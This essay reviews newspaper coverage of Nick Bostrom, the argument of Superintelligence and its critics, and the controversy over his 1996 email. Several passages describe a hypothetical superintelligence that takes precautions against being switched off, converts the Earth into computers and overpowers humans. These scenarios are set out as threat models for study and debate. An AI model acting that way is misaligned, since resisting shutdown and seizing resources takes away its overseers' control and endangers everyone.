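# The Guardian's reporting on Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence and the Future of Humanity Institute

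## Bostrom, his institute and the argument of Superintelligence

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who studies the long-term future of humanity and the technologies that could cut it short. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) argues that machines far more capable than people may one day exist, and that they could destroy humanity unless somebody works out beforehand how to control them.

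The Guardian, a British daily, and the Observer, for many years its Sunday sister paper, have published articles about Nick Bostrom since 2006. They interviewed him about using technology to improve human beings, reviewed Superintelligence and profiled him. In 2024 they reported on the end of his Future of Humanity Institute and revisited a 1996 email that Bostrom himself has called disgusting.

### Bostrom and the institute

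Bostrom was born in Helsingborg in 1973. Besides philosophy, he studied mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence (AI) for his first degree at Gothenburg, and then physics and computational neuroscience, before finishing a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. He taught at Yale for two years, then came to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow. In a 2002 paper he defined an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition therefore also covers a catastrophe that people survive but that leaves them unable ever to achieve much again.

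James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. Only a small part of it went to Bostrom's institute, enough to pay a few people for three years, according to Tom Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) that draws heavily on interviews with its staff. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy housed the group, though many of its members were not philosophers. According to the closing statement on FHI's website, their disciplines included computer science, mathematics and economics, and they worked on "big-picture questions for human civilization". They did not have to teach. Early recruits included Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology.

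Three movements come up whenever journalists write about FHI, and the institute had a different connection with each.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he and Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community of the 1990s. In its first years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom's critics and defenders disagree about how broadly the term "eugenics" applies here. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity, historically often by coercion.

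Ord was one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. He had read the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone willing to ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also spend the coat's price to save a child far away. He took it literally and pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. With William MacAskill, then a graduate student, he set up a charity whose members give a tenth of their income.

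Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a moral priority. Ough traces it to the philosopher Derek Parfit, the economist John Broome and Bostrom. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argued that the future could hold so much happiness that any delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. Many effective altruists later adopted longtermism, and their donors helped pay for FHI's research.

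*Superintelligence* started as one chapter of a book about catastrophic risks in general. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and Bostrom dropped the other subjects.

### The argument of the book

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. He considers several routes to such an intellect, including copying a human brain into software, but gives most of his attention to AI. He gives no date for its arrival. In Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview from the year the book was published, he cited a survey of AI experts in which the median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, and added that it could come much sooner or much later.

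The next step concerns speed. A machine that is good at designing machines could improve itself, and the improved version could do the same again. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise that might follow. Bostrom describes the process with two quantities. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The rate at which intelligence grows is the first divided by the second:

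dI/dt = O / R

While human engineers do all the work, O depends on how many of them there are. Once the machine does most of the work itself, O rises with I. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that R rises in step with I, growth is only linear and there is no explosion. The outcome therefore depends heavily on R, which nobody knows how to measure. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper written to refute this part of the book, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. That objection seems fair. The formula shows what an explosion would require, but not how likely one is.

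Bostrom thinks very intelligent machines could not be relied on to have good aims, which makes a fast rise matter more. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives his reasons and sets out two of the book's central claims. One, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it.

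Many people find this hard to accept. A reader who commented under the publisher's interview objected that no superhuman intelligence would set out to maximize the number of paperclips, because that is not an intelligent goal. But Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would grasp and obey, a machine could lack that kind of rationality and still plan better than anyone on Earth. The thesis claims only that such combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that they are likely. Bostrom adds, however, that a simple goal such as calculating the digits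 of pi would probably be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values.

His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An agent has a reason to survive, because it can then keep working on its goal. It also has a reason to keep that goal unchanged, because a future version with a different goal would stop working on this one. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom objects to calling these tendencies "drives", as the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had done, because the word suggests a psychological urge, and an agent can pursue an intermediate goal without one, as people do when they file their tax returns.

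The paper also lists exceptions, which summaries tend to leave out. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with good advisers might not need to be clever itself. An agent with powerful rivals may have little left to acquire. Bostrom admits that the strategic reasoning in such cases is poorly understood. The thesis is most convincing for a single superintelligence that nobody can oppose.

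Together, these claims lead to the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what is good for people. Bostrom wants it solved before the first such machine exists, since there may be no second attempt. In the interview with Oxford University Press, he answered the suggestion that people could simply pull the plug by saying that a superintelligent agent would foresee this and take precautions. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against humans if every human had an off-switch on the back of the neck. The book discusses ways to confine a machine or limit its abilities, but he does not expect them to hold forever, so in the end its goals have to be right.

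The book makes the same point with a fable. Some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a servant. One of them, Scronkfinkle, wants to learn how to tame an owl first. The others go off to look for the egg, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

### The Riemann example

One example in *Superintelligence* is a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproved when the book appeared. The goal sounds harmless, and at first the machine would just do mathematics.

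Suppose the machine becomes superintelligent. More computing hardware raises its chance of finding an answer, and its goal sets no limit on how much hardware is enough. It therefore has a reason to turn all the matter it can reach into computers, eventually including the whole Earth. People are made of atoms it could use, and they might switch it off before it solves the hypothesis. The machine need not hate anyone, and it could even be helpful for years, as long as helping served the calculation. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom imagines a very similar agent that calculates the digits of pi, and writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to calculate more digits in a world without humans.

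A machine that only ever maximizes its chance of success may not stop once it has a proof, even though the proof achieves this goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's reasoning for a machine told to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still become slightly more certain that there really are ten, and a small gain in certainty serves its goal better than doing nothing. A machine with a proof could keep checking it for the same reason. Bostrom himself states that this holds only if the checking uses up nothing the machine values and no better action is available.

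The scenario is older than the book. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) reports that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky is said to have devised a version in which the machine uses up the entire solar system. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that stories of this kind project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a clever machine need not want to take over the world. This mostly fails as a reply to Bostrom, whose own premise is that intelligence and goals are separate. The Riemann machine takes the planet only because it is useful for arithmetic. Pinker would have a stronger argument if he said that nobody has to build a machine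 with one unlimited goal. *Superintelligence 12* lists some alternatives, such as aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals that are easy to fulfil, and a reader in the discussion below it pointed out that people usually settle for a good enough answer. I think the real disagreement is about whether such limits would survive in a very capable system.

Philosophers have since challenged the convergence thesis more directly. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. Bostrom writes of raising the chances of success. By that standard, a step that improves the odds by one part in a billion promotes the goal, as does one that doubles them, and the wording alone does not determine which steps an agent would take. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, has a more practical doubt. He told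 Ough that AI seems to be heading towards many systems rather than one that breaks out and takes over, though he allowed that it might yet turn back towards the scenario Bostrom described.

### The articles in the Guardian and the Observer

The Guardian's parent group owned the Observer from 1993 until 22 April 2025, when Tortoise Media, a news company, took it over. Every Observer article discussed here dates from those years. The Guardian's website also carried the Observer's articles, so it is easy to credit the wrong paper.

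The known pieces are these, in order:

- **9 May 2006, the Guardian.** John Sutherland, "The ideas interview: Nick Bostrom". The subject was transhumanism, eight years before the book.
- **17 July 2014, the Guardian.** Caspar Henderson's review of *Superintelligence*, together with James Lovelock's *A Rough Ride to the Future*. It came out two weeks after the book's British publication.
- **12 June 2016, the Observer.** Tim Adams, "Nick Bostrom: 'We are like small children playing with a bomb'", a profile.
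- **19 April 2024, the Guardian.** Nick Robins-Early, "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher", a news report three days after the closure.
- **28 April 2024, the Observer.** Andrew Anthony, "'Eugenics on steroids'", a longer article on what the rest of its headline called the institute's "toxic and contested legacy".

The following account of these articles relies on quotations and descriptions published by other writers, not on the articles' full text. The quotations therefore appear without the text that surrounded them.

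## The 2014 review and the 2016 profile

The Guardian published Caspar Henderson's review of *Superintelligence* on 17 July 2014, more than two weeks before Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter. Even the most sophisticated machines so far were "intelligent in only a limited sense", Henderson wrote, and expectations that AI would soon overtake people had first come to nothing in the 1960s. Still, he thought "one would be ill-advised to dismiss the possibility altogether". He also mentioned that some of Bostrom's colleagues worried more about nuclear war or future weapons based on nanotechnology and biotechnology.

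### Do failed forecasts count against the book?

The remark about limited machines was true in 2014, when a program that played chess well could do nothing else, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on what machines could do then. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) complained that writers kept trying to debunk the book's famous admirers by listing the limits of current AI. He thought they had missed the point that, even if highly intelligent systems are decades away, making them safe is hard enough to justify starting the research now. Henderson, however, didn't treat those limits as a reason to ignore the danger.

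Henderson's objection about the 1960s is better, because if experts have wrongly announced the arrival of thinking machines before, the next announcement deserves less trust. Bostrom acknowledges this history near the beginning of the book. In a passage that *‘Superintelligence’ an enjoyable read* (2016) quotes, he writes that people have expected machines with general intelligence since the invention of computers in the 1940s. His own summary of expert opinion gives human-level machines no more than "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century. Hardly any event could refute such a loose forecast, so it avoids Henderson's objection, but readers also learn little from it.

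The failed forecasts still weaken the book's case somewhat, because the mid-century estimate came from experts, and experts in this field have a poor record. Timing also affects how much anyone should spend on the problem today, because a danger due in 2040 is more pressing than one due in 2400. The record does not affect the book's central claim that a superintelligence would be hard to control if one were built, whenever that happened. Later forecasts could also prove too late, even though those from the 1960s were too early.

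Sam Altman, the future head of OpenAI, raised another difficulty in *Machine Intelligence* (2015), a pair of blog posts. He wrote that once a program does something well, such as playing chess or the quiz show Jeopardy, people tend to change the definition of intelligence and decide that the problem was never very hard. A critic who does this can go on calling machines intelligent "in only a limited sense" for ever. But Altman admitted that machines had made little progress in 40 years on the parts that seemed hardest, such as learning and creativity.

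### The other newspapers

The Financial Times reviewed the book four days before the Guardian did. Its science editor found the language opaque in places, which he blamed on Bostrom being a philosophy professor, but he accepted the main conclusion. He thought the risk was large enough for society to start working out now how to give machines good values. He went further than Henderson, who only advised against dismissing the possibility.

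The Economist was closer to Henderson. It said that Bostrom had to spend much of the book on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture" and that the prospect of a second intelligent species on Earth seemed remote, but that the consequences would be so great that the subject deserved hard thinking anyway. Tom Chivers of the Telegraph found the book difficult but rewarding. The newspapers largely agreed that the question was worth asking, though they disagreed about how likely superintelligence was and how well Bostrom wrote. That agreement was a real success, because when he began writing the book, Bostrom told The Spectator Australia, almost nobody except science fiction authors took an interest in the subject.

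### Two longer assessments

Brundage accepted most of the argument. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis", Bostrom's name for the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. He found the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses persuasive, and agreed that a superintelligence would by default do what people asked for rather than what they wished they had asked for.

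He was less sure about the intelligence explosion and cited three people's doubts about it. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" just means being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace examined Bostrom's claim that growth could speed up sharply once an AI does most of the work of improving itself. She found surprisingly little evidence that more effort, as measured by funding, makes a technology progress faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that intelligence might reach a limit because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

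Bostrom can answer these doubts only in part. He never claimed that a fast rise was certain, and Brundage acknowledges that Bostrom qualifies the idea heavily. But the control problem is worst when one machine gets so far ahead that nobody can oppose it, and Hanson disputes that scenario. If Hanson is right, people would still have to deal with machines that have bad goals, but they would probably get more than one attempt.

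The policy chapters disappointed Brundage most. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which few people would oppose, but he says little about which technologies these are or how to do this. He calls for AI projects to work together but doesn't explain how to get competing companies to do so. Brundage added that AI already affected billions of people, so governing it more democratically might matter even if superintelligence never arrived.

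Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, was much more critical. In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) he observed that people quoted Bostrom "as gospel" and read the book as an account of machine learning, whether or not Bostrom meant it that way. Like other critics, he objected that Bostrom never defines intelligence, but his more original objections concern prediction, communication and goals.

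An intelligent agent has to predict the results of its actions, and its errors build up the further ahead it predicts. Beyond a certain point, extra computing power hardly helps, as in weather forecasting. Lawrence compares this to machine tools. People built tools that could make more precise tools, and eventually achieved precision far beyond that of the human hand, but never infinite precision. He expects intelligence to level off in a similar way, but concedes that the limit is probably far above the human level, which is most of what Bostrom's argument requires.

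His point about communication comes with some arithmetic. Divide the rate at which a system computes by the rate at which it can communicate. A computer that does ten billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second scores about 10. For a person, Lawrence assumes 10^15 operations a second in the brain and 100 bits a second of communication:

10^15 / 10^2 = 10^13

People can therefore share only a tiny part of what they think, and have to guess the rest. Lawrence suspects that much of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence, developed out of this. If so, a machine without the same bottleneck might never beat people at everything. The idea is interesting, but it does not weaken Bostrom's argument much, because his definition requires superiority only in *virtually* all domains. A machine could be worse than people at sympathy and still be better at strategy.

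Lawrence denies that a machine with one simple final goal could be superintelligent, because even the simplest human balances many conflicting goals. He calls the machine in Bostrom's examples a "savant idiot", brilliant at planning but stupid about what to plan for. He also rejects the idea that a machine would keep making paperclips to become slightly more certain that it had made enough. He argues that an intelligent agent holds back and saves its energy when the outcome is uncertain.

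But this follows from Lawrence's definition of intelligence as using information to *save energy* in pursuit of a task. In Bostrom's sense of the word, an agent saves energy only if energy is useful for something it values, and a machine whose only goal is to increase its paperclip count has no reason to hold back if acting doesn't set back that goal. Bostrom's reply works as logic, but Lawrence has experience on his side on the separate question of whether engineers would ever build such a machine. He says that the objective functions people give to learning systems suit narrow tasks, such as sorting images into categories, and look little like a final goal for a whole agent.

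Lawrence also made a criticism that has held up, which was that Bostrom ignored the enormous amounts of data, much of it personal, that made the AI of 2016 work. He thought rules about data offered an immediate way to control AI. Despite his criticisms, the Future of Humanity Institute invited him to give a seminar and discuss them.

### Musk, Gates and Altman

On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that the book was worth reading and that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* reproduces the message, and its headline introduces Bostrom through his link to Musk, as the press came to do. The Guardian still did so in 2024, calling him an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher". The book reached number 17 on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for that August. Bill Gates recommended it in March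 2015 and again on 1 June 2016. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* reported that the second time he paired it with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, an introduction to machine learning. Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

These recommendations brought money as well as readers. Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, and Brundage reports that $1.5 million of it went towards a centre led by Bostrom. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, dates a change in public debate to the book's success, with people who feared that humanity would destroy itself increasingly worrying about AI as well as nuclear war and ecological disaster. The book's effect is hard to separate from that of its admirers, or from the progress of AI in the same years.

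The book's fame did not strengthen its argument and may have obscured it. In a sceptical lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) named Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking among those who had applauded the book, and argued that science fiction had helped to revive the idea behind it. The Register noted that many readers expected unrelieved pessimism. Bostrom told its reporter that extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were both possible, and that he concentrated on the bad ones to find out what work they required.

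Bostrom had also given an interview to Ian Sample for the Guardian's Science Weekly podcast when the book was new. He thought humanity could survive any natural threat, but perhaps not its own inventions. He did not expect machines to enslave people, because he thought a machine that overtook humans would keep improving until it did every job far better than they could, and so would not need their labour.

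### The bomb and the owl

Tim Adams's profile of Bostrom appeared in the Observer on 12 June 2016, eleven days after Gates's second recommendation. Its headline quoted Bostrom: "We are like small children playing with a bomb".

The image is more about people than machines. A child with a bomb means no harm but doesn't know what it can do. Bostrom made the same point to The Register when he said it was "not clear that our wisdom has kept pace" with our technology. The comparison makes an alarming headline, but it leaves out the benefits Bostrom sees in AI, which he believes could bring "a really utopian future" if people prepare for it properly.

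The sparrow fable, which Adams's profile also covered, is a better guide to the book because the sparrows have good reasons for wanting an owl. In the publisher's text, *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014), they hope it will help build their nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. When Scronkfinkle raises a worry, Pastus, the elder, replies that finding an egg will be difficult enough, so they should start there. Two or three birds stay behind to work on taming, which they soon find exceedingly difficult, "especially in the absence of an actual owl to practice on", and they fear that the flock will come back too soon.

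Bostrom dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle, but he gives Pastus a serious argument, and Lawrence makes much the same one. In 1865 Jules Verne correctly predicted that people would travel to the moon and that Americans would get there first, but he thought they would be fired from a huge gun. A century spent drafting safety rules for that gun would have been wasted. The fable doesn't refute this argument, but it does show why waiting for the owl is dangerous too.

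The fable is also less clear than its admirers think. A reader in *Superintelligence reading group section 1*, an online discussion, showed it to some acquaintances and told them the book's title. Most came nowhere near the intended message and tended to think the story was about the futility of trying to subdue nature. This was a casual, small test, but it suggests that the fable mainly persuades those who already know the argument.

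### Henderson's doubt in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Bostrom had given his imaginary machine this same problem. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

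Progress on more ordinary work has been fast too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR, the organisation that produced the paper, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

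Henderson's description of AI was right in 2014 and is badly out of date now. If Bengio's wall exists, it is not at the human level in mathematics, where everyone who had tried the hypothesis had failed. Some people still hold a version of the old doubt. In April, Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, praised Bostrom's book and wished everyone had read it in time, but contrasted "true" artificial intelligence with "the LLM crap we have now", meaning large language models such as Claude. By the end of the year, that position was hard to defend. Even so, these results fall short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. Lawrence also deserves some credit for predicting that people and machines would work together for a long time, since Alpöge and Claude did work together.

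We can learn much less about control from the proof. Somebody has now used an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis without the Earth being destroyed, but this doesn't refute Bostrom, whose example needs a superintelligence with no other goal. It also doesn't show that the control problem is solved. Mathematicians could trust the proof before Rubinstein had finished his readable account of it because Lean can check a proof that nobody fully understands, but no program can check an AI's goals in that way.

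## The 1996 email and the 2023 apology

Most of the early coverage of Bostrom dealt with his ideas about machines and human enhancement. In January 2023 he published, with an apology, an email he had written in August 1996 as a 23-year-old student in London. Reporters turned to the email, which contained a racist claim about intelligence and a racial slur. Fifteen months later Andrew Anthony wrote in the Observer that the apology had done little to placate Bostrom's critics, partly because he "conspicuously failed to withdraw his central contention" about race and intelligence, and that Bostrom "seemed to make a partial defence of eugenics". Whether Anthony's criticism is fair depends on the exact wording of the email and the apology.

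### The message and the argument after it

In August 1996, members of the Extropians' unmoderated mailing list were arguing about how bluntly to state offensive opinions. Bostrom joined in on 24 August with an email titled *Re: Offending People's Minds*. He wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective way of thinking and speaking", and that the more repugnant a statement was, the more it appealed to him, as long as it was logically correct. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", a sentence he said he liked and thought was true.

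He then explained the sentence. From what he had read, he thought black people probably had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, and he believed that IQ was closely related to what people normally call smart and stupid. He admitted that he might be wrong about the facts. He denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. But he wrote that most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, which he spelled out using a slur. He concluded that blunt talk suited the list but might work badly on outsiders, and that anyone who tried it should be prepared for "some personal damage".

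In the email, Bostrom used the slur to show what other people would hear, but he made the claim about intelligence as his own view. He did not say what caused the difference he believed in, and did not mention genes or eugenics.

Sarah Marr (1996), another member of the list, answered that nobody can be uncompromisingly objective while choosing words for their repugnance. She also warned that this sort of talk, including a post by another member, could do "collateral damage to Extropianism as a whole". The day after his message, Bostrom suggested that "stupid" might lose its sting if people used it as though it had none. Marr replied that gay people had reclaimed "queer" by applying it to themselves, and that this doesn't work when other people apply it. On 26 August Bostrom wrote that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". In another message that day, which Marr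 quoted, he wondered whether an educator could teach many people to tell his sentence from the hateful one. On 30 August he was still explaining the sentence and asked whether his correspondent had mistaken it for a claim about *all* black people. Eric Watt Forste (1996) told him that freeing such statements from their emotional baggage was probably not worth it.

These exchanges bear on two things Bostrom said in 2023. He said he had apologised within 24 hours, which may be true, since a person can apologise for giving offence and then go on arguing. He also said that the email did not accurately represent his views even in 1996. That is harder to believe, because he spent six days defending the sentence and explaining what it meant. Perhaps he meant that the tone misrepresented him, but he did not say so.

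### Why Bostrom published it

Bostrom wrote in *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, that he had "caught wind" of somebody searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. He thought it would have been best to leave the old messages forgotten, but he feared that people would pick out the most offensive parts, frame them maliciously and use them in "smear campaigns", so he decided to release the worst of his own contributions first. Ough names the searcher as Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, and writes that Bostrom knew Torres was likely to publish the email.

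Bostrom doesn't use Twitter, so his colleague Anders Sandberg posted the document there. Ough dates the post to 9 January, but an effective altruist who wrote about it that week dated it to 11 January. The later date fits the press coverage better, because the first reports came out on the 12th. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* noted that Bostrom had reprinted the message with the slur uncensored and that he did not explicitly apologise for the substance of his comments about IQ. Anthony made more or less the same complaint about the IQ comments the following year.

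### Did he withdraw the claim?

Some of the apology counts strongly against Anthony. Bostrom wrote "I completely repudiate this disgusting email" and said he rejected it "utterly". In the ordinary sense of the words, completely repudiating an email includes repudiating its main claim. At least one of Bostrom's defenders complained at the time that critics were ignoring this.

The slur is the only part of the email that Bostrom singles out for condemnation. He never writes that the claim about average IQ was false, or that he no longer believes it. On his "actual views", he says that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare is deeply unfair and leads to unequal social outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He calls this a "huge moral travesty" and lists charities he has supported, including the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global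 Network.

That passage is compatible with the email, though it sounds like a retraction. Bostrom gave a cause for some differences but did not say whether the one he had asserted in 1996, without explaining it, was real. Reporters interpreted this omission differently. The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, wrote that he thought there might be a disparity between white and black people, although the sentence in question does not mention any race.

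Bostrom then asked whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability. He answered that this was not his area of expertise, that he had no particular interest in it, and that he would let people with more relevant knowledge debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors play any role "in addition to environmental factors". Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* summarised him as saying that differences are due to unequal access, which makes him sound more definite than he was, because he accepted environmental causes but left the genetic question open.

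Bostrom's plea of ignorance about genetics in the 2023 apology works badly, although pleading ignorance is usually respectable for a philosopher. His lack of expertise had not kept him from having an opinion about race and IQ in 1996. The 1996 email also had not mentioned genetics, so he raised the question himself and then declined to answer it, though it was more inflammatory than the one he had to answer.

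Anthony's judgement therefore holds for the specific claim about intelligence, but he passes over the sweeping repudiation at the start of the apology. It conspicuously lacks a sentence saying that the claim was wrong, which would have settled the matter.

### The passage on eugenics

*Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in Oxford's older student newspaper, Cherwell, noted that Bostrom had also raised the subject of eugenics himself. He asked whether he supported it and answered "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He wrote that people had committed some of the last century's worst atrocities in its name, but that academic bioethicists sometimes use the word much more broadly. Their use can include, for example, the view that prospective parents having IVF should have access to genetic screening, as they already do in Britain and the United States. He said he would favour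 some uses of such techniques and oppose others, but generally supported "wide parental choice", including some choices that would count as enhancement rather than therapy.

Anthony's description of this as a partial defence of eugenics is accurate only in the broad sense of "eugenics", which covers some practices that Bostrom defends. It would mislead a reader who thinks of forced sterilisation, because Bostrom rejects eugenics as people commonly understand it. Parents who screen embryos are also trying to have a healthy child rather than improve a population, although the population would change if enough of them made similar choices.

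Vice found a stronger link elsewhere in his work. Bostrom had listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity's future, meaning that people with less intellectual achievement might have more children until the species became "less brainy but more fertile". The early eugenicists had the same worry about the heredity of a whole population. But Bostrom did not think the threat very serious, because he expected human evolution to be far too slow to matter before other developments overtook it, and he thought genetic engineering could solve the problem anyway. The passage gives critics a reason to ask about his views on heredity, but it contains no proposal to control who has children.

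### The argument among effective altruists

The affair divided effective altruists. The *Bostrom apology* page on the EA Forum, their main online forum, lists a critical response by Habiba Banu with 231 votes and a defence by a user called Cinera with 156. An anonymous post with 97 votes called on Bostrom to step down as director of FHI while remaining a professor and senior researcher.

Banu found the apology defensive and thought Bostrom showed a lack of ownership by stressing the age of the email, the poor quality of other people's posts on the list and his fear of a smear campaign. She also thought the claim was wrong, and reckless because he had made it without regard for its history. American eugenics programmes sterilised roughly 60,000 people, she wrote, and defendants at Nuremberg cited the American eugenicist Madison Grant. Her scientific objections were that culture affects IQ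 scores, that differences in environment explain gaps in attainment much better, and that the global databases of IQ are poor evidence. The last objection is especially damaging to the email, because Bostrom had compared black people with "mankind in general" and offered no evidence beyond "what I have read".

Cinera, a Nigerian who had moved to Britain and was training to work on AI safety, thought slightly better of Bostrom after the apology. Cinera wrote that the email was tasteless, but that Bostrom had been a student when he wrote it and had regretted it at the time. Cinera was impressed that Bostrom had not compromised his "epistemic integrity" by professing more acceptable views that he didn't hold. Another defender wrote that it would have been wrong for Bostrom to pretend to be certain that races do not differ in intelligence.

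Defenders who took this line conceded most of Anthony's point. Anthony blamed Bostrom for not withdrawing the claim, and they praised him for much the same omission, so they could not also hold that he had plainly taken it back. Other defenders relied on a different interpretation of the apology, in which "completely repudiate" covered everything, including the claim.

Cinera's critics disputed the idea that honesty was enough. One, who was also black, asked whether anybody would praise the epistemic integrity of someone who turned out to deny the Holocaust. Someone replied that this depends on the evidence, and that even if the claim about IQ was false, the evidence for it was less flimsy than a Holocaust denier's. Another critic asked whether one man's integrity was worth the harm to black members and to the movement's work on malaria and existential risk. Cinera answered that a movement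 whose leading thinkers felt pressure to distort their views would do less good in the end.

A more modest criticism seems better than any of these. One commenter argued that Bostrom could have written a much better apology without saying anything he didn't believe. For example, he could have left out the mention of smear campaigns at the beginning and shown that he understood why the email hurt people. If so, his honesty does not excuse most of the apology's faults.

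On 12 January the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, condemned Bostrom's words and the "callous discussion of ideas that can and have harmed Black people". Its statement opened with the principle that all people count equally. Habryka, who had been in the movement for almost ten years, objected that this was not really one of its core beliefs. For instance, many health economists' measures give more weight to saving the young than the old. Others replied that the principle just means one person's wellbeing matters as much as another's.

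They were arguing about something Bostrom had not denied. Whether a claim about average IQ is true doesn't depend on how much anyone's wellbeing is worth, and even in 1996 he had said that he didn't think it fair to treat black people badly. The Centre later explained that it had not meant to suggest he disagreed with the principle. Its staff had drafted the text as a short quotation for journalists, and the Centre said that posting it on the forum was a mistake.

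### Oxford's investigation

An Oxford spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the university and its Faculty of Philosophy were investigating the email, and that the university condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed. On 13 January the faculty issued its own statement, which Cherwell printed. The faculty said that it did not moderate its members' opinions but had no room for hate speech, and that it rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language". It described these as the views in the "historic email and their recent apology", so the faculty's board apparently did not think Bostrom had disavowed them in the apology.

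Some students wanted more, including Deborah Ogunnoiki, a third-year classics student who also studied philosophy. She told Cherwell it terrified her that someone who might have taught her could suggest that her race made her less intelligent. She felt the department was protecting Bostrom more than its black students.

The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation. According to Ough, it barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI, and it would not discuss the institute's position with his staff because that was the director's job. Some staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it "insensitive".

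The university wrote to Bostrom with the outcome on 10 August 2023, saying that it did not "consider you to be a racist or that you hold racist views" and that it thought his apology sincere. He returned to his official duties. There is a separate dispute over whether the affair contributed to the institute's closure eight months later.

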